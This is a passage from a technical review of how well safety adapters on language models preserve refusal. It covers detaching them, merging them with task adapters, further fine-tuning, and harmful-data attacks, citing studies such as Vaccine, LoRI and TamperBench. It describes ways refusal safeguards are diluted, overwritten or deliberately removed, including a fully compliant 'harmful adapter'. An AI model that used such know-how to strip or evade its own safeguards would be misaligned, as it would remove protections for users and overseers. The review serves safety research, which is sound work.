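The gate may not be the only reason capability was preserved. On three smaller Qwen models, the average gate score was less than 0.1 higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, yet GSM8K accuracy changed by little more than a point. Unless mathematics questions scored far lower than other safe prompts, the adapter ran at a similar strength on them as on unsafe prompts. The training method also penalised large updates, which may have limited the damage to capability.

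### Who can detach an adapter

Detaching an adapter requires control over the weights that the model runs on. Anyone who downloads a model with its safety adapter in a separate file can leave that file out. Merging the adapter into the model does little to prevent its removal when the original weights are public, as they are for many open models. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that even unreleased original weights can sometimes be recovered if the publisher releases several adapted versions of the same model.

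The operator of a hosted model has the same control. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that operators could raise an adapter's strength when a user repeatedly attempts jailbreaks. An operator can also use this setting to lower the strength, deliberately or by mistake.

Users of a hosted model can only send and receive text, so they cannot detach the adapter or choose its strength. They can try a jailbreak, but that does not change the weights. A gate that sets the adapter's strength based on the prompt gives users some indirect influence over it through their wording. *CLEAR* acknowledges the weakness that if the gate gives a harmful prompt a score near zero, the model answers almost as if the adapter were not there.

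## Merging a safety adapter with other adapters

An operator may have separate adapters for safety, mathematics and programming and want a single model that does all three jobs. Merging the adapters avoids keeping several versions of the model or switching adapters between requests. But a merge usually applies the safety adapter at less than full strength, and it adds updates trained without regard for refusal. Either change can make the model fail to refuse, and a lower refusal rate alone does not show which was responsible.

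### Three ways to combine adapters

The simplest merge is a weighted sum of the updates. With each adapter's scaling factor already included in its B, it is

W = W₀ + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂

Concatenation produces exactly the same weights but keeps the result as an adapter. The software places λ₁B₁ and λ₂B₂ side by side to make a wider matrix, and stacks A₁ on top of A₂ to make a taller one. Multiplying the two gives λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂. The ranks add, so four rank-32 adapters become one adapter with a rank of up to 128.

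A third method keeps the rank at 32 by combining the thin matrices separately and multiplying them afterwards. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, call this linear merging. For two adapters it gives

(λ₁B₁ + λ₂B₂)(λ₁A₁ + λ₂A₂) = λ₁²B₁A₁ + λ₂²B₂A₂ + λ₁λ₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last bracket contains the cross terms. In B₁A₂, an input that matches the second adapter's input directions produces a change along the first adapter's output directions. If the first adapter is for safety and the second for mathematics, an arithmetic question could produce part of the change that normally leads to a refusal. Neither training run included this combination, so neither optimized it to be useful or harmless.

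The linear merging formula also squares the coefficients, so a weight of 0.4 leaves only 0.16 of each original update, unless the software multiplies each thin matrix by the square root of the weight instead. Reversing the sign of every number in both B₁ and A₁ leaves B₁A₁ unchanged but reverses the sign of both cross terms, so two safety adapters that behave identically on their own can behave differently after a linear merge.

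### Dilution and interference

An example with invented numbers shows the two ways a merge can remove refusal. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever a score, the refusal margin, is above zero. The base model's margin is −2, and the safety adapter adds 3.

| Setting | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | −2 | Answers |
| Safety adapter at full strength | −2 + 3 = 1 | Refuses |
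| Safety adapter at half strength | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 | Answers |
| Safety adapter at full strength, plus a task adapter worth −1.5 | −2 + 3 − 1.5 = −0.5 | Answers |

Halving the safety adapter (dilution) and keeping it whole while adding an update that lowers the margin (interference) both result in a margin of −0.5. An operator can fix dilution by raising the safety coefficient above two-thirds. Fixing interference requires shrinking or replacing the task adapter, or making the safety adapter stronger than it was in training. A merge that halves both adapters has both problems, and its margin is −2 + 1.5 − 0.75 = −1.25.

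To separate the two causes, a researcher can run the safety adapter alone at the coefficient it had in the merge. If the model no longer refuses harmful requests, dilution is enough to explain the loss. If it still refuses, the other adapters must have contributed.

The example also shows why refusal to a single prompt can disappear suddenly. A user would notice no change if the margin fell from 1 to 0.1, but a further fall of 0.2 turns a refusal into an answer. The quality of an essay or a conversation, by contrast, can decline gradually. Over a large set of harmful prompts, each with its own margin, the refusal rate may also fall gradually. It drops sharply only if many prompts have similar margins.

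An instruction-tuned model may already have a positive margin before any adapters are added. Dilution can then only move the merged model back towards its original refusal rate. In the toy example, if the merged model refuses less often than the original, the cause would be interference. Margins in real networks do not add this simply, but comparing the merged model with the original is still informative.

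In *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe several ways that merged adapters can interfere with each other. Updates that point in opposite directions partly cancel, while those that point in the same direction can add up to a change about twice as large as either adapter makes alone, which often harms general instruction following. Even nearly orthogonal updates can conflict, because one adapter may shift the internal vectors that the other operates on.

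They also propose a measure, called retention, of how much an adapter's benefit survives:

retention = (score after merging − score with no adapter) / (score with the adapter alone − score with no adapter)

Tang and colleagues' numerical results come from a simulator and pilot runs, so their definitions are more useful here than their figures. Retention, the share of an adapter's benefit that survives merging, depends on the model's score with no adapter. Suppose a safety adapter achieves 90% refusal alone and 80% after merging. The adapter kept 89% of its benefit if the underlying model refused nothing, but only half if that model already refused 70% of the requests.

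Rounding can add to dilution when an operator folds the merged update into low-precision weights. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values within each block of weights. If the original weights already sit on those values, any change smaller than half the gap to the next value is rounded away. A lower merging coefficient shrinks the changes, so more of them are lost. This arithmetic alone is not enough to predict how much refusal would be lost, because the model's behaviour depends on many weights together.

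### Four adapters in one model

Zhang and colleagues trained separate adapters for language understanding, school mathematics, programming and safety. They used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, without the "Instruct" label of the instruction-tuned versions, so most of the refusal probably came from the safety adapter. But they did not report how often either model refused without a safety adapter, so retention cannot be calculated. The safety adapter also learned more than refusal, because its training data was a general instruction dataset with 2,000 safety examples added.

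The safety score is the percentage of requests that the model refused in HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests, so a higher score is safer. The language understanding score is an average over eight benchmarks, and the mathematics score is accuracy on GSM8K. The programming score is the share of HumanEval problems that the model solved in at least one of ten attempts.

Besides concatenation and linear merging, they tested three methods that discard some of the numbers in the thin matrices first. Magnitude pruning discards the smallest. TIES discards the smallest and then combines only values whose signs agree. DARE discards values at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. The results on Llama were:

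| Adapters and merging method | Language understanding | Mathematics | Programming | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapters, each alone | 87.1 | 64.4 | 50.8 | 91.6 |
| Ordinary, concatenation | 85.0 | 57.8 | 22.3 | 84.4 |
| Ordinary, linear | 84.8 | 54.1 | 23.3 | 79.4 |
| Ordinary, magnitude pruning | 81.9 | 50.3 | 42.4 | 74.4 |
| Ordinary, TIES | 72.6 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 77.8 |
| Ordinary, DARE | 79.1 | 48.9 | 53.5 | 74.1 |
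| LoRI adapters, each alone | 87.3 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 92.8 |
| LoRI, concatenation | 83.2 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 86.6 |
| LoRI, linear | 82.5 | 53.8 | 60.3 | 85.9 |

Zhang and colleagues designed LoRI adapters to reduce interference, and the rows here are for the dense version. They compared every merge with LoRI adapters used alone, but ordinary adapters are a fairer baseline for ordinary merges. The ordinary programming adapter scored only 50.8 alone, so concatenation lowered its score by 28.5 points, not the 40.9 suggested by the comparison with LoRI.

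Zhang and colleagues conclude that plain merging hurts programming and safety most. This is clearly right for programming on Llama, but safety fell by 7.2 points under concatenation, about as much as mathematics (6.6). The drop in safety is still serious, because the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse rose from 8.4% to 15.6%. DARE and TIES restored programming to slightly above its original score but reduced safety more than concatenation did.

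The pattern was different on Mistral. Concatenating ordinary adapters lowered the programming score only from 45.3 to 44.1, but cut the refusal rate from 91.9% to 75.6%. DARE, the least safe method for ordinary adapters on Llama, was the safest on Mistral, with a refusal rate of 83.4%. Merging the same dense LoRI adapters on Mistral gave a refusal rate of 68.4% with TIES and 89.1% with DARE. An operator would therefore need to test refusal for each model and merging method rather than rely on a general ranking.

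The safety adapter was not the main cause of the programming loss on Llama. When Zhang and colleagues concatenated only the three ordinary adapters, the programming score was 21.8, about the same as with the safety adapter included. They used a coefficient of 0.5 for three adapters and 0.4 for four, so the two merges are not perfectly matched.

The four-way merge scaled the safety adapter to 0.4 of its trained strength and combined it with three other adapters that changed the same matrices. Zhang and colleagues did not test the safety adapter alone at 0.4, so the safety loss could come from dilution of the safety adapter, interference from the other adapters, or both.

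### Making the updates nearly orthogonal

LoRI changes how the adapters learn, so that they interfere less when someone merges them later. A still starts with random numbers, but LoRI leaves it fixed and trains only B. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. The A matrices of two adapters therefore overlap very little, or A₂A₁ᵀ ≈ 0 after suitable scaling. The overlap between the complete updates is

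⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ = trace(B₁ᵀB₂A₂A₁ᵀ)

which is close to zero whenever A₂A₁ᵀ is.

A sparse version also limits which entries of B can change. It first trains B in full and records the positions of the largest 10% of its entries across the whole model. It then resets B to zero and trains again, changing only those positions. This trains about 0.05% as many values as the model has parameters, compared with about 1% for an ordinary adapter. After concatenation on Llama with a coefficient of 0.3, the sparse adapters had a safety score of 84.7, down from 93.8 alone.

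When adapters were concatenated on Llama, the near-orthogonality of the dense version of LoRI prevented most of the loss in programming ability but little of the loss in safety. Programming fell by one point, compared with 28.5 with ordinary adapters. Safety fell by 6.2 points, compared with 7.2 with ordinary adapters, although the resulting score of 86.6 was the highest of any merge on that model. The safety benefit was larger on Mistral, where safety fell by 10.9 points with LoRI and 16.3 with ordinary adapters.

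Dilution might explain the rest of the safety loss, since LoRI does nothing to restore the safety adapter's strength. Another test by Zhang and colleagues shows that reducing dilution can increase interference. When they merged three sparse LoRI adapters without the safety one, higher coefficients improved language understanding but tended to harm programming, as one would expect if dilution limited the first skill and interference limited the second. They published no similar breakdown for refusal.

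Interference also remains possible, because orthogonal updates still act on each other's inputs. A random 32-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space captures, on average, 0.8% of the squared length of any given vector. This average is the same for vectors from mathematical and harmful prompts, so the mathematics adapter still changes the model's calculations on harmful prompts. LoRI also does not restrict how much the B matrices of different adapters overlap, so both updates can write to the same output directions.

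Zhang and colleagues consider merging insufficient when an operator needs strong safety guarantees. They recommend training each task adapter on top of the safety adapter instead.

### Adding safety to a harmful task adapter

In the LoRI experiment, the other adapters were trained on ordinary task data. Merging is a harder test of a safety adapter when the task adapter has learned to comply with harmful requests. Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, using Llama-2-7B-chat, an instruction-tuned model that already refused harmful requests. They trained a task adapter on 30 examples that told the model to be absolutely obedient, which removed much of its refusal behaviour. They trained the safety adapter on a similarly small set of harmful prompts, paired with outright refusals or with softer replies that explained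 the problem.

They then merged the two using

ΔW = (1 − λ)ΔW_task + λΔW_safety

GPT-4 rated the answers to harmful requests from HEx-PHI from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share rated 5. That rate was 44.2% with the task adapter alone. It fell slowly to 32.9% as λ rose to 0.3, then dropped to 2.0% at 0.4. The average rating also fell sharply between 0.3 and 0.4, from 2.64 to 1.14, so the drop was not just an effect of counting only the worst answers.

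This looks like the threshold in the toy example, but the experiment cannot show what moved the model across it. Raising λ strengthens the safety adapter and weakens the task adapter at the same time. If the adapters contribute s and t to the refusal margin, the total is

m₀ + (1 − λ)t + λs

and each increase of 0.1 in λ adds 0.1(s − t). A result that depends only on s − t cannot reveal how much of the improvement came from more safety and how much from less obedience. Running the task adapter alone at 0.6 would have helped, because the underlying model might have started refusing again without any safety adapter.

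Merging at λ = 0.4 preserved the model's MMLU score but made it refuse more harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Gudipudi and colleagues describe 0.3 as the more balanced setting, even though about a third of the answers to harmful requests still received the worst rating.

### Keeping harmful behaviour out of the task adapter

Another approach is to stop the task adapter from learning harmful behaviour, and then merge it with a safety adapter. *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure for this called Buffer-and-Reinforce, designed for companies that fine-tune models on data supplied by customers. The paper's main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused many requests.

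The company first trains an adapter on harmful questions and answers, so that the model answers almost anything. It keeps this harmful adapter attached but frozen while it trains a second adapter on the customer's data. Because the model already produces harmful answers, the second adapter learns little from any harmful examples in that data. The company then detaches the harmful adapter, which restores the original model's refusals.

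The company also has a safety adapter, which it trained to restore refusal while the harmful adapter was attached. It merges this with the customer's adapter at half strength each. Ham and colleagues add one more step, which reduces the part of the safety update that writes to the same output directions as the customer's update:

W = W₀ + ½[ΔW_user + (I − αQQᵀ)ΔW_safety]

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions that span the outputs of the customer's adapter. The merge is a plain average at α = 0 and removes the whole shared part at α = 1. Ham and colleagues chose α = 0.1.

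The test used 1,000 customer examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest came from GSM8K. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 75.2 and a GSM8K accuracy of 68.4%. The full procedure gave a harmful score of 8.4 and an accuracy of 77.5%. The merged model was also safer than the company's original model, which had a harmful score of 19.2.

Ham and colleagues compared their method with three others on the same kind of adapters. Theirs was the most accurate of the four but not the safest. LoRA-LEGO, which splits adapters into rank-one pieces and groups similar ones, had a lower harmful score of 6.4, with an accuracy of 74.2%. TIES scored 7.9 and 74.8%, and task arithmetic, another name for the weighted addition of updates, scored 12.4 and 70.9%. A plain average was safer than all four, with a harmful score of 4.7 and an accuracy of 74.0%. Averaging is also a weighted sum, so task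 arithmetic's much worse result presumably reflects different coefficients or a different way of combining the thin matrices.

Ham and colleagues also compared the plain average with their projection in other conditions:

| Harmful examples in customer data | Harmful adapter attached during customer training | Plain average: harmful score / accuracy (%) | With projection: harmful score / accuracy (%) |
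|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 4.7 / 74.0 | 8.4 / 77.5 |
| 10% | No | 9.6 / 67.3 | 21.8 / 56.6 |
| None | Yes | 4.3 / 74.1 | 8.9 / 76.4 |
| None | No | 3.8 / 68.9 | 8.5 / 75.5 |

The projection roughly doubled the harmful score in every row. In the second row, the customer's adapter had learned harmful behaviour as well as mathematics, and Ham and colleagues suggest that the projection protected the harmful behaviour along with the mathematics. In the other rows, refusal also weakened although the customer's adapter contained little or nothing harmful, so some of the safety adapter's effect may lie in output directions that it shares with the mathematics adapter.

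One result does not fit this explanation well. Setting α to 0.1, which removes only a tenth of the shared part, raised the harmful score from 4.7 to 8.4, while removing all of it raised the score only to 8.7. If refusal depended on the shared directions in a simple way, removing ten times as much should have raised the score much more.

The safety adapter still worked at half strength, perhaps partly because of how the company trained it. It had to overcome a strong tendency to comply in order to restore refusal in a model with a harmful adapter attached. In the terms of the toy example, it probably learned to add more to the margin than the original model needs, so its contribution could be halved without the margin falling below zero. The original model's own refusals would have helped too. Ham and colleagues did not test a base model, where the adapter would have had to supply all the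 refusal itself.

The merged model was also less robust against attackers who adapt their prompts. PAIR and TAP, which use another language model to rewrite prompts repeatedly, produced harmful scores of 27.0 and 20.0. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning did much worse, with scores of 68.4 and 53.0.

### Defective adapters

Some apparent interference comes from an adapter that was never suitable for the merge. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) studied public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measuring mathematics and programming but not refusal, so its findings apply to safety only by analogy.

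They propose two checks before any merge. The adapter's configuration file should name the exact model the operator is using, and the adapter's update should be large enough to have an effect. One public "code" adapter failed the second check because its update was so small that the model's outputs hardly changed. Another adapter was listed for Llama-3.1, but its developer had trained it on Llama-3, an earlier model with the same architecture.

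When Aharon and colleagues added four suitable adapters to the model at full strength, GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.5 percentage points. In a direct comparison from a separate run, it fell by 9.2 points with only suitable adapters and by 21.7 points when two of them were replaced with defective ones, one made for the wrong model and one nearly empty. Nearly all the difference came from the adapter for the wrong model. Adding it to the four suitable adapters lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 38.1%, while adding the nearly empty one lowered it only to 61.2%.

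Even the loss with suitable adapters may have little to do with conflict between them. On their own, the mathematics and general-language adapters lowered GSM8K accuracy by 4.7 and 5.3 points, the code adapter lowered it by 2.2, and the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, almost exactly what the merge produced, so testing each adapter alone would have predicted the result. The figures come from more than one run, so the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the adapters' separate effects caused most of the loss.

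Halving all four updates restored GSM8K accuracy to 70.5%, compared with 70.7% for the original model. This worked because the mathematical ability was in the underlying model, and smaller updates disturbed it less. The same approach could protect refusal that an instruction-tuned model already has, but it would weaken refusal that exists only in one of the adapters, because that adapter's update would shrink too.

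Aharon and colleagues randomly sampled 80 adapters from search results for two specific models, and only six passed both checks. Most of the failures were adapters for a different version of the model, and they may work well on that version. A quick test of behaviour might not catch such a mismatch. On ten short prompts, the adapter for the wrong model changed next-word predictions by an amount within the range of the suitable adapters.

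An operator could miss a safety adapter with a near-empty update as easily as one that silently failed to load, so they should compare refusal rates with and without the adapter before merging. An adapter that passes the two checks can still be unsafe. Aharon and colleagues note that a valid adapter can contain a backdoor or a jailbreak.

### When suppressed behaviour returns

Refusal training suppresses behaviour that a model could otherwise produce, and merging may weaken other kinds of suppression in a similar way. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, studied models that began to write out their reasoning despite training and instructions to give only the final answer. Zou trained two medical adapters on Qwen3-14B, one on general medical text and the other on examples of following instructions. Reasoning markers appeared more often as the medical-text adapter's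 weight in the merge increased, even when the prompt explicitly prohibited them.

Zou attributes this to interference in the last six to ten layers. But the coefficients of the two adapters always summed to one, so giving more weight to the medical-text adapter also diluted the adapter that suppressed the reasoning. The paper's headline figure, a 3- to 15-fold increase in reasoning markers, compares the medical-text adapter alone with the instruction adapter alone, not a mixture of the two. Zou also acknowledges that the medical data may have contained reasoning markers, in which case the medical-text adapter could have taught the behaviour rather than uncovered it.

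The study is therefore weak evidence about refusal, but it illustrates a problem with testing adapters one at a time. The instruction adapter could pass a test for unwanted reasoning at full strength but fail it at the strength used in a merge. More generally, a merged model can fail a safety test that each of its adapters passed separately.

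## Further fine-tuning after safety has been trained into an adapter

Unlike merging, further fine-tuning trains the model again on new data, such as medical questions or a customer's own examples. The loss measures only how well the model fits that data. Unless the operator adds safety examples, the loss doesn't penalise the model for refusing fewer harmful requests, so refusal can decline even if nobody intends it.

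The operator can continue training the safety adapter itself, or freeze it and train a second adapter on top. Either way, the model may stop refusing, but only the first option changes the weights learned in safety training.

### Training the same adapter again

Further training changes the safety adapter's thin matrices, B and A, by δB and δA, and their product becomes

(B + δB)(A + δA) = BA + δB·A + B·δA + δB·δA

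BA is the old safety update, and the new training added the other three terms. The adapter file stores only the new thin matrices, so an operator without a copy of the old ones cannot separate the safety update from the rest.

Early in the new training, δB and δA are both small, so the last term is negligible. The term δB·A responds only to inputs in the safety adapter's input directions, which are determined by A, and B·δA can change the output only in the safety adapter's output directions. The first steps of learning medicine therefore have to reuse directions set by safety training. A new adapter starts with a random A, so its first changes respond to input directions that barely overlap with the safety adapter's.

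Further fine-tuning that reuses these directions is likely, but not certain, to overwrite the refusal behaviour. The values in A and B can change without changing their product, and a new skill may use a direction without weakening its effect on refusal. Limited rank increases the risk somewhat, because a single rank-8 adapter has at most eight directions for both refusal and the new skill, while two such adapters have up to sixteen.

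### Training a second adapter

In the other arrangement, the operator folds in the safety adapter, or keeps it attached but frozen, and then trains only the new adapter:

W₁ = W₀ + ΔW_safety

W₂ = W₀ + ΔW_safety + ΔW_task

The second stage cannot alter any number in W₀ or ΔW_safety. Refusal can still fail, because the effect of the safety update depends on the vectors it receives. Suppose a harmful prompt used to send the vector x into some matrix. The task adapter has changed the calculations in earlier layers, so the same prompt now sends x′. The output changes from

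(W₀ + ΔW_safety)x

to

(W₀ + ΔW_safety)x′ + ΔW_task x′

The safety update now acts on inputs that may never have appeared in its training, and the task update adds its own contribution. The task adapter can push the toy refusal margin used for merging below zero even with the safety adapter at full strength.

A loss of refusal in this arrangement is a loss of behaviour without any erasure of the safety weights. Subtracting the second update brings the behaviour back, apart from rounding:

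W₂ − ΔW_task = W₀ + ΔW_safety = W₁

This recovery follows from arithmetic, whatever the task adapter has learned. If the task update were exactly −ΔW_safety, W₂ would equal W₀ and contain no trace of safety training, but subtracting the task update would still restore refusal. Recovery therefore shows that the operator kept the two updates separate, not that safety survived in the combined weights.

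### A second adapter on customer data

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) tested the two-adapter arrangement soon after researchers showed that a few harmful examples could undo a model's safety training. It focused on companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. The experiments started from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, not the chat version, so most of the refusal had to come from the adapter.

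The first adapter had rank 8 and changed only the attention part of each layer. Huang and colleagues trained it on 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers, folded it in, and trained a second rank-8 adapter on 1,000 customer examples. Most of these came from SST2, a task in which the model labels a sentence "positive" or "negative". The rest were harmful questions with harmful answers. The harmful scores below come from 500 new prompts:

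| Harmful share of customer data | No safety adapter | Ordinary safety adapter | Vaccine safety adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| 1% | 65.6 | 49.8 | 42.2 |
| 5% | 81.0 | 52.6 | 42.8 |
| 10% | 77.6 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| 20% | 79.2 | 60.0 | 56.6 |

With an ordinary safety adapter, the harmful score rose from 48.6 after fine-tuning on clean data to 60.0 when a fifth of the data was harmful. Without one, it rose from 34.2 to 79.2, so the adapter still kept the score 19 points lower at the highest share of harmful data. Accuracy on SST2, the customer's task, stayed between 94% and 95% with the ordinary safety adapter, so a company that checked only that task would have missed the rise in the harmful score.

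The ordinary safety adapter was weak to begin with. With elastic weight consolidation, a comparison method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier training, the harmful score stayed at 50.6 for every share of harmful data. This suggests that the ordinary safety-trained model started at about 50. If so, fine-tuning on clean data made it little or no less safe, and the largest share of harmful data raised its harmful score by about ten points. The second stage was also gentle, with a learning rate one hundredth of that used for safety training.

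Fine-tuning on other customer tasks removed more of the safety adapter's benefit. With a small share of harmful examples mixed into school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the harmful score was 68.4 with the ordinary safety adapter and 78.4 without it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the scores were 67.8 and 72.6. The adapter therefore lowered the score by 10 points on mathematics and about 5 on general instructions, compared with about 30 in the matching SST2 runs. The mathematics runs used more examples and more passes through them, and both tasks required longer answers, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

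The method in the last column of the table tries to prepare the safety adapter for later disturbance. Huang and colleagues noticed that customer training moved the model's internal vectors for the original safety prompts, and moved them further when more of the data was harmful. This is the change from x to x′ described above. Their method trains against the worst small change of this kind:

minimise over the weights [ maximum over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(weights, ε) ]

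Here L is the loss on the safe responses, ε is a change added to the internal vectors, and ρ limits its size. For each batch, a first pass finds the change that would raise the loss most, and a second pass trains the model to give the safe response with that change added. The extra pass roughly doubles the training time.

The method lowered the harmful score by 9.8 points when 5% of the data was harmful, but by only 3.4 points when 20% was. In the ordinary model, the vectors began to drift faster after about 1,000 steps of customer training, and the loss on safe responses began to rise at about the same time. Huang and colleagues infer that drift causes the loss of safety. The timing is consistent with this, but harmful examples could also cause both changes independently.

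### When a one-word answer counts as safe

In the first row of the table, after fine-tuning on clean customer data, the model with no safety training had a lower harmful score (34.2) than the one with a safety adapter (48.6). Huang and colleagues read the responses to explain this odd result.

The pretrained model's harmful score was 72.6 before any fine-tuning. Training on clean SST2 data more than halved it, although the data had nothing to do with safety. Every answer in SST2 is a single word, and the model learned to answer harmful questions the same way. Asked how to make counterfeit money, it replied "counterfeit". The classifier correctly marked such replies harmless, although they were not refusals.

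Mixing in a few harmful examples taught the model to write full answers again. With just ten harmful examples in 1,000 (1%), the harmful score was already 65.6. The model with the safety adapter had learned from its safety data to write complete sentences, so whenever it failed to refuse, it could give a full harmful answer.

The rise from 34.2 to 79.2 is therefore a poor measure of lost safety, because that model had no safety training and most of the rise came from its return to answering in sentences. Harmful data raised the score only about seven points above that of the untouched pretrained model. The 48.6 in the next column may also be too low, if some of the safety-trained model's replies were short and useless.

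Huang and colleagues conclude that whether fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model less safe depends on the model and the dataset, disputing an earlier finding that it consistently does. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) supports them with a test of an instruction-tuned Llama model whose safety was in the model itself, not in an adapter. Its refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% after training with an ordinary adapter on harmless data. When 5% of the data was explicitly harmful, attacks succeeded 94% to 96% of the time on two models. The content of the new data affected safety far more than further training itself did.

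### One adapter or two

Huang and colleagues also compared the two arrangements directly. They repeated the experiment with a single adapter, which first learned safety and then the customer's task. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the accuracy on the task:

| Safety training | Customer task | One adapter | Two adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | SST2 | 58.2 / 95.0% | 55.7 / 94.4% |
| Ordinary | AG News (sorting news by topic) | 59.0 / 88.8% | 53.4 / 89.4% |
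| Ordinary | GSM8K | 70.6 / 18.6% | 77.6 / 23.2% |
| Vaccine | SST2 | 55.2 / 95.0% | 48.9 / 93.6% |
| Vaccine | AG News | 53.4 / 89.4% | 47.8 / 89.2% |
| Vaccine | GSM8K | 68.4 / 21.6% | 69.4 / 20.2% |

Keeping the safety weights in a separate adapter helped by only 2.5 to 6.3 points on the two classification tasks, and the result was seven points worse on GSM8K with ordinary safety training. The benefit should have been much larger if overwriting were the main cause of lost refusal. With 500 prompts, chance alone could produce a difference of about six points between two scores, so most of these gaps are hard to distinguish from noise.

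A plausible explanation for the GSM8K result is that a fresh adapter, which has spare directions, learns everything in the customer's data more thoroughly, including the harmful examples. Consistent with this, the two-adapter model with ordinary safety training also learned more mathematics, scoring 23.2% against 18.6%. The safety weights would then stay intact, but the new adapter's opposing update would be stronger.

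### One adapter from safety to other skills

Zhang and colleagues considered merging insufficient where safety is critical, so they used the one-adapter arrangement instead. They first trained a safety adapter, then trained separate copies of it on language understanding, mathematics and programming.

After the safety stage alone, ordinary adapters and both versions of LoRI had refusal rates between 91.6% and 93.8% on Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues show the refusal rates after the second stage in charts. They describe the ordinary adapter's forgetting as severe, and worst after training on language understanding, which had by far the largest training set at about 170,000 examples. The dense version of LoRI forgot less, and the sparse version forgot the least. They report that the sparse version outperformed the dense adapter trained on safety alone.

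The sparse version limits how much later training can overwrite, because A is fixed and each task can change only its own 10% of the entries in B. Zhang and colleagues found that the selections for different tasks overlapped by about 1%. If that means 1% of all the entries in B, it is the overlap expected from two random selections of 10%, and later training could change about a tenth of the entries that hold the safety training. The rest would keep their values, so in this respect the sparse adapter is more like two separate adapters than one shared adapter.

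This result supports overwriting as a cause more strongly than Huang and colleagues' comparison does. However, the sparse version may have forgotten less partly because it learned less. Changing so few entries also limits how far the second stage can move the model in total, and the sparse version generally learned the new skills less well than the dense one.

The severe loss after the language-understanding stage may also be related to answer format. The eight datasets in that stage contain yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. If a model learned to answer everything with one of the options, its refusal rate on harmful requests would fall even if its replies were useless. On the measure Huang and colleagues used, the same habit made a model look safer. An operator who sees only one of these measures could therefore mistake a change in answer format for a large gain or loss in safety.

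### Hiding knowledge and never learning it

Circuit breaking is one of the safeguards that work without teaching refusal. It trains low-rank adapters to make the model's internal vectors for text on a dangerous topic perpendicular to the original vectors, which scrambles the model's processing of that topic, while keeping the vectors for ordinary text unchanged.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compared circuit breaking with filtering the pretraining data, a safeguard that needs no adapter. They pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, without instruction tuning. For some, they first removed documents related to biological threats, so the models had little chance to learn the subject. They applied circuit breaking to a model trained on the unfiltered data. They then tested all the models on harmless biology questions, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

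Before further training, the two safeguards performed about equally well. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on WikiText, a general collection of encyclopedia articles. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on scientific texts related to biological threats, far more than the circuit-breaking models did.

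The filtered models learned nothing about the subject from the WikiText articles, so the circuit-breaking model cannot have learned about it from them either. The knowledge must have been in that model's weights throughout, and a little unrelated training was enough to disturb the adapter's effect and expose that knowledge.

This comparison does not show that adapters are a poor place to train safety behaviour. The safeguarded model still had the knowledge, which the filtered model had never acquired. A safeguard trained into all the weights might have failed just as quickly, since it too would have left the knowledge in place. Filtering also does not replace refusal. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it, whereas circuit breaking made the models much worse at using it.

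### Are adapters to blame?

It is tempting to conclude from these failures that safety in an adapter is unusually fragile. To test that, one has to separate the format that holds the safety training from the format of the later training. The two are easy to confuse, because researchers use low-rank adapters for both. The studies fall into the following groups:

| Where the safety training was | Later training through an adapter | Later training of all the weights |
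|---|---|---|
| In an adapter | Huang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
| In the model's own weights | *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* | None of the studies so far |

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) covers both cells of the bottom row. It tests how well 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters keep refusing after someone modifies them. The developers of the ordinary models released them as complete sets of weights, without a separate safety adapter. Hossain and colleagues describe the Llama models as having had substantial safety training, and say the details for the Mistral and Qwen models are unknown.

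For each model and each type of modification, researchers searched for the training settings that weakened refusal most while lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. They scored the responses with StrongREJECT, on a scale from 0 (safest) to 1. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one type of modification. Safety training in a model's own weights can therefore fail too, so adapters cannot be the only cause.

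Later training on harmful data gave almost the same average score whether it changed all the weights (0.82) or used a low-rank adapter (0.81). Harmless data also raised the scores, but by much less. These are the worst results from a deliberate search, so they show how much damage is possible, not how much an ordinary customer's data would do. Some of the 21 models are base models, which had no refusal training to lose, so a high score for them means only that they learned to comply.

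These results do not show that safety trained into an adapter lasts as long as safety trained into all the weights. Tests in which heavy fine-tuning defeats every safeguard give little evidence about which would fail first under light fine-tuning. Comparing figures between studies does not help, because the models, safety data and later training all differ.

A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same safety data, one through an adapter and the other by updating all the weights. It would then fine-tune both copies further in the same way and record how quickly each stopped refusing harmful requests. A brief search found no such study, though one may exist.

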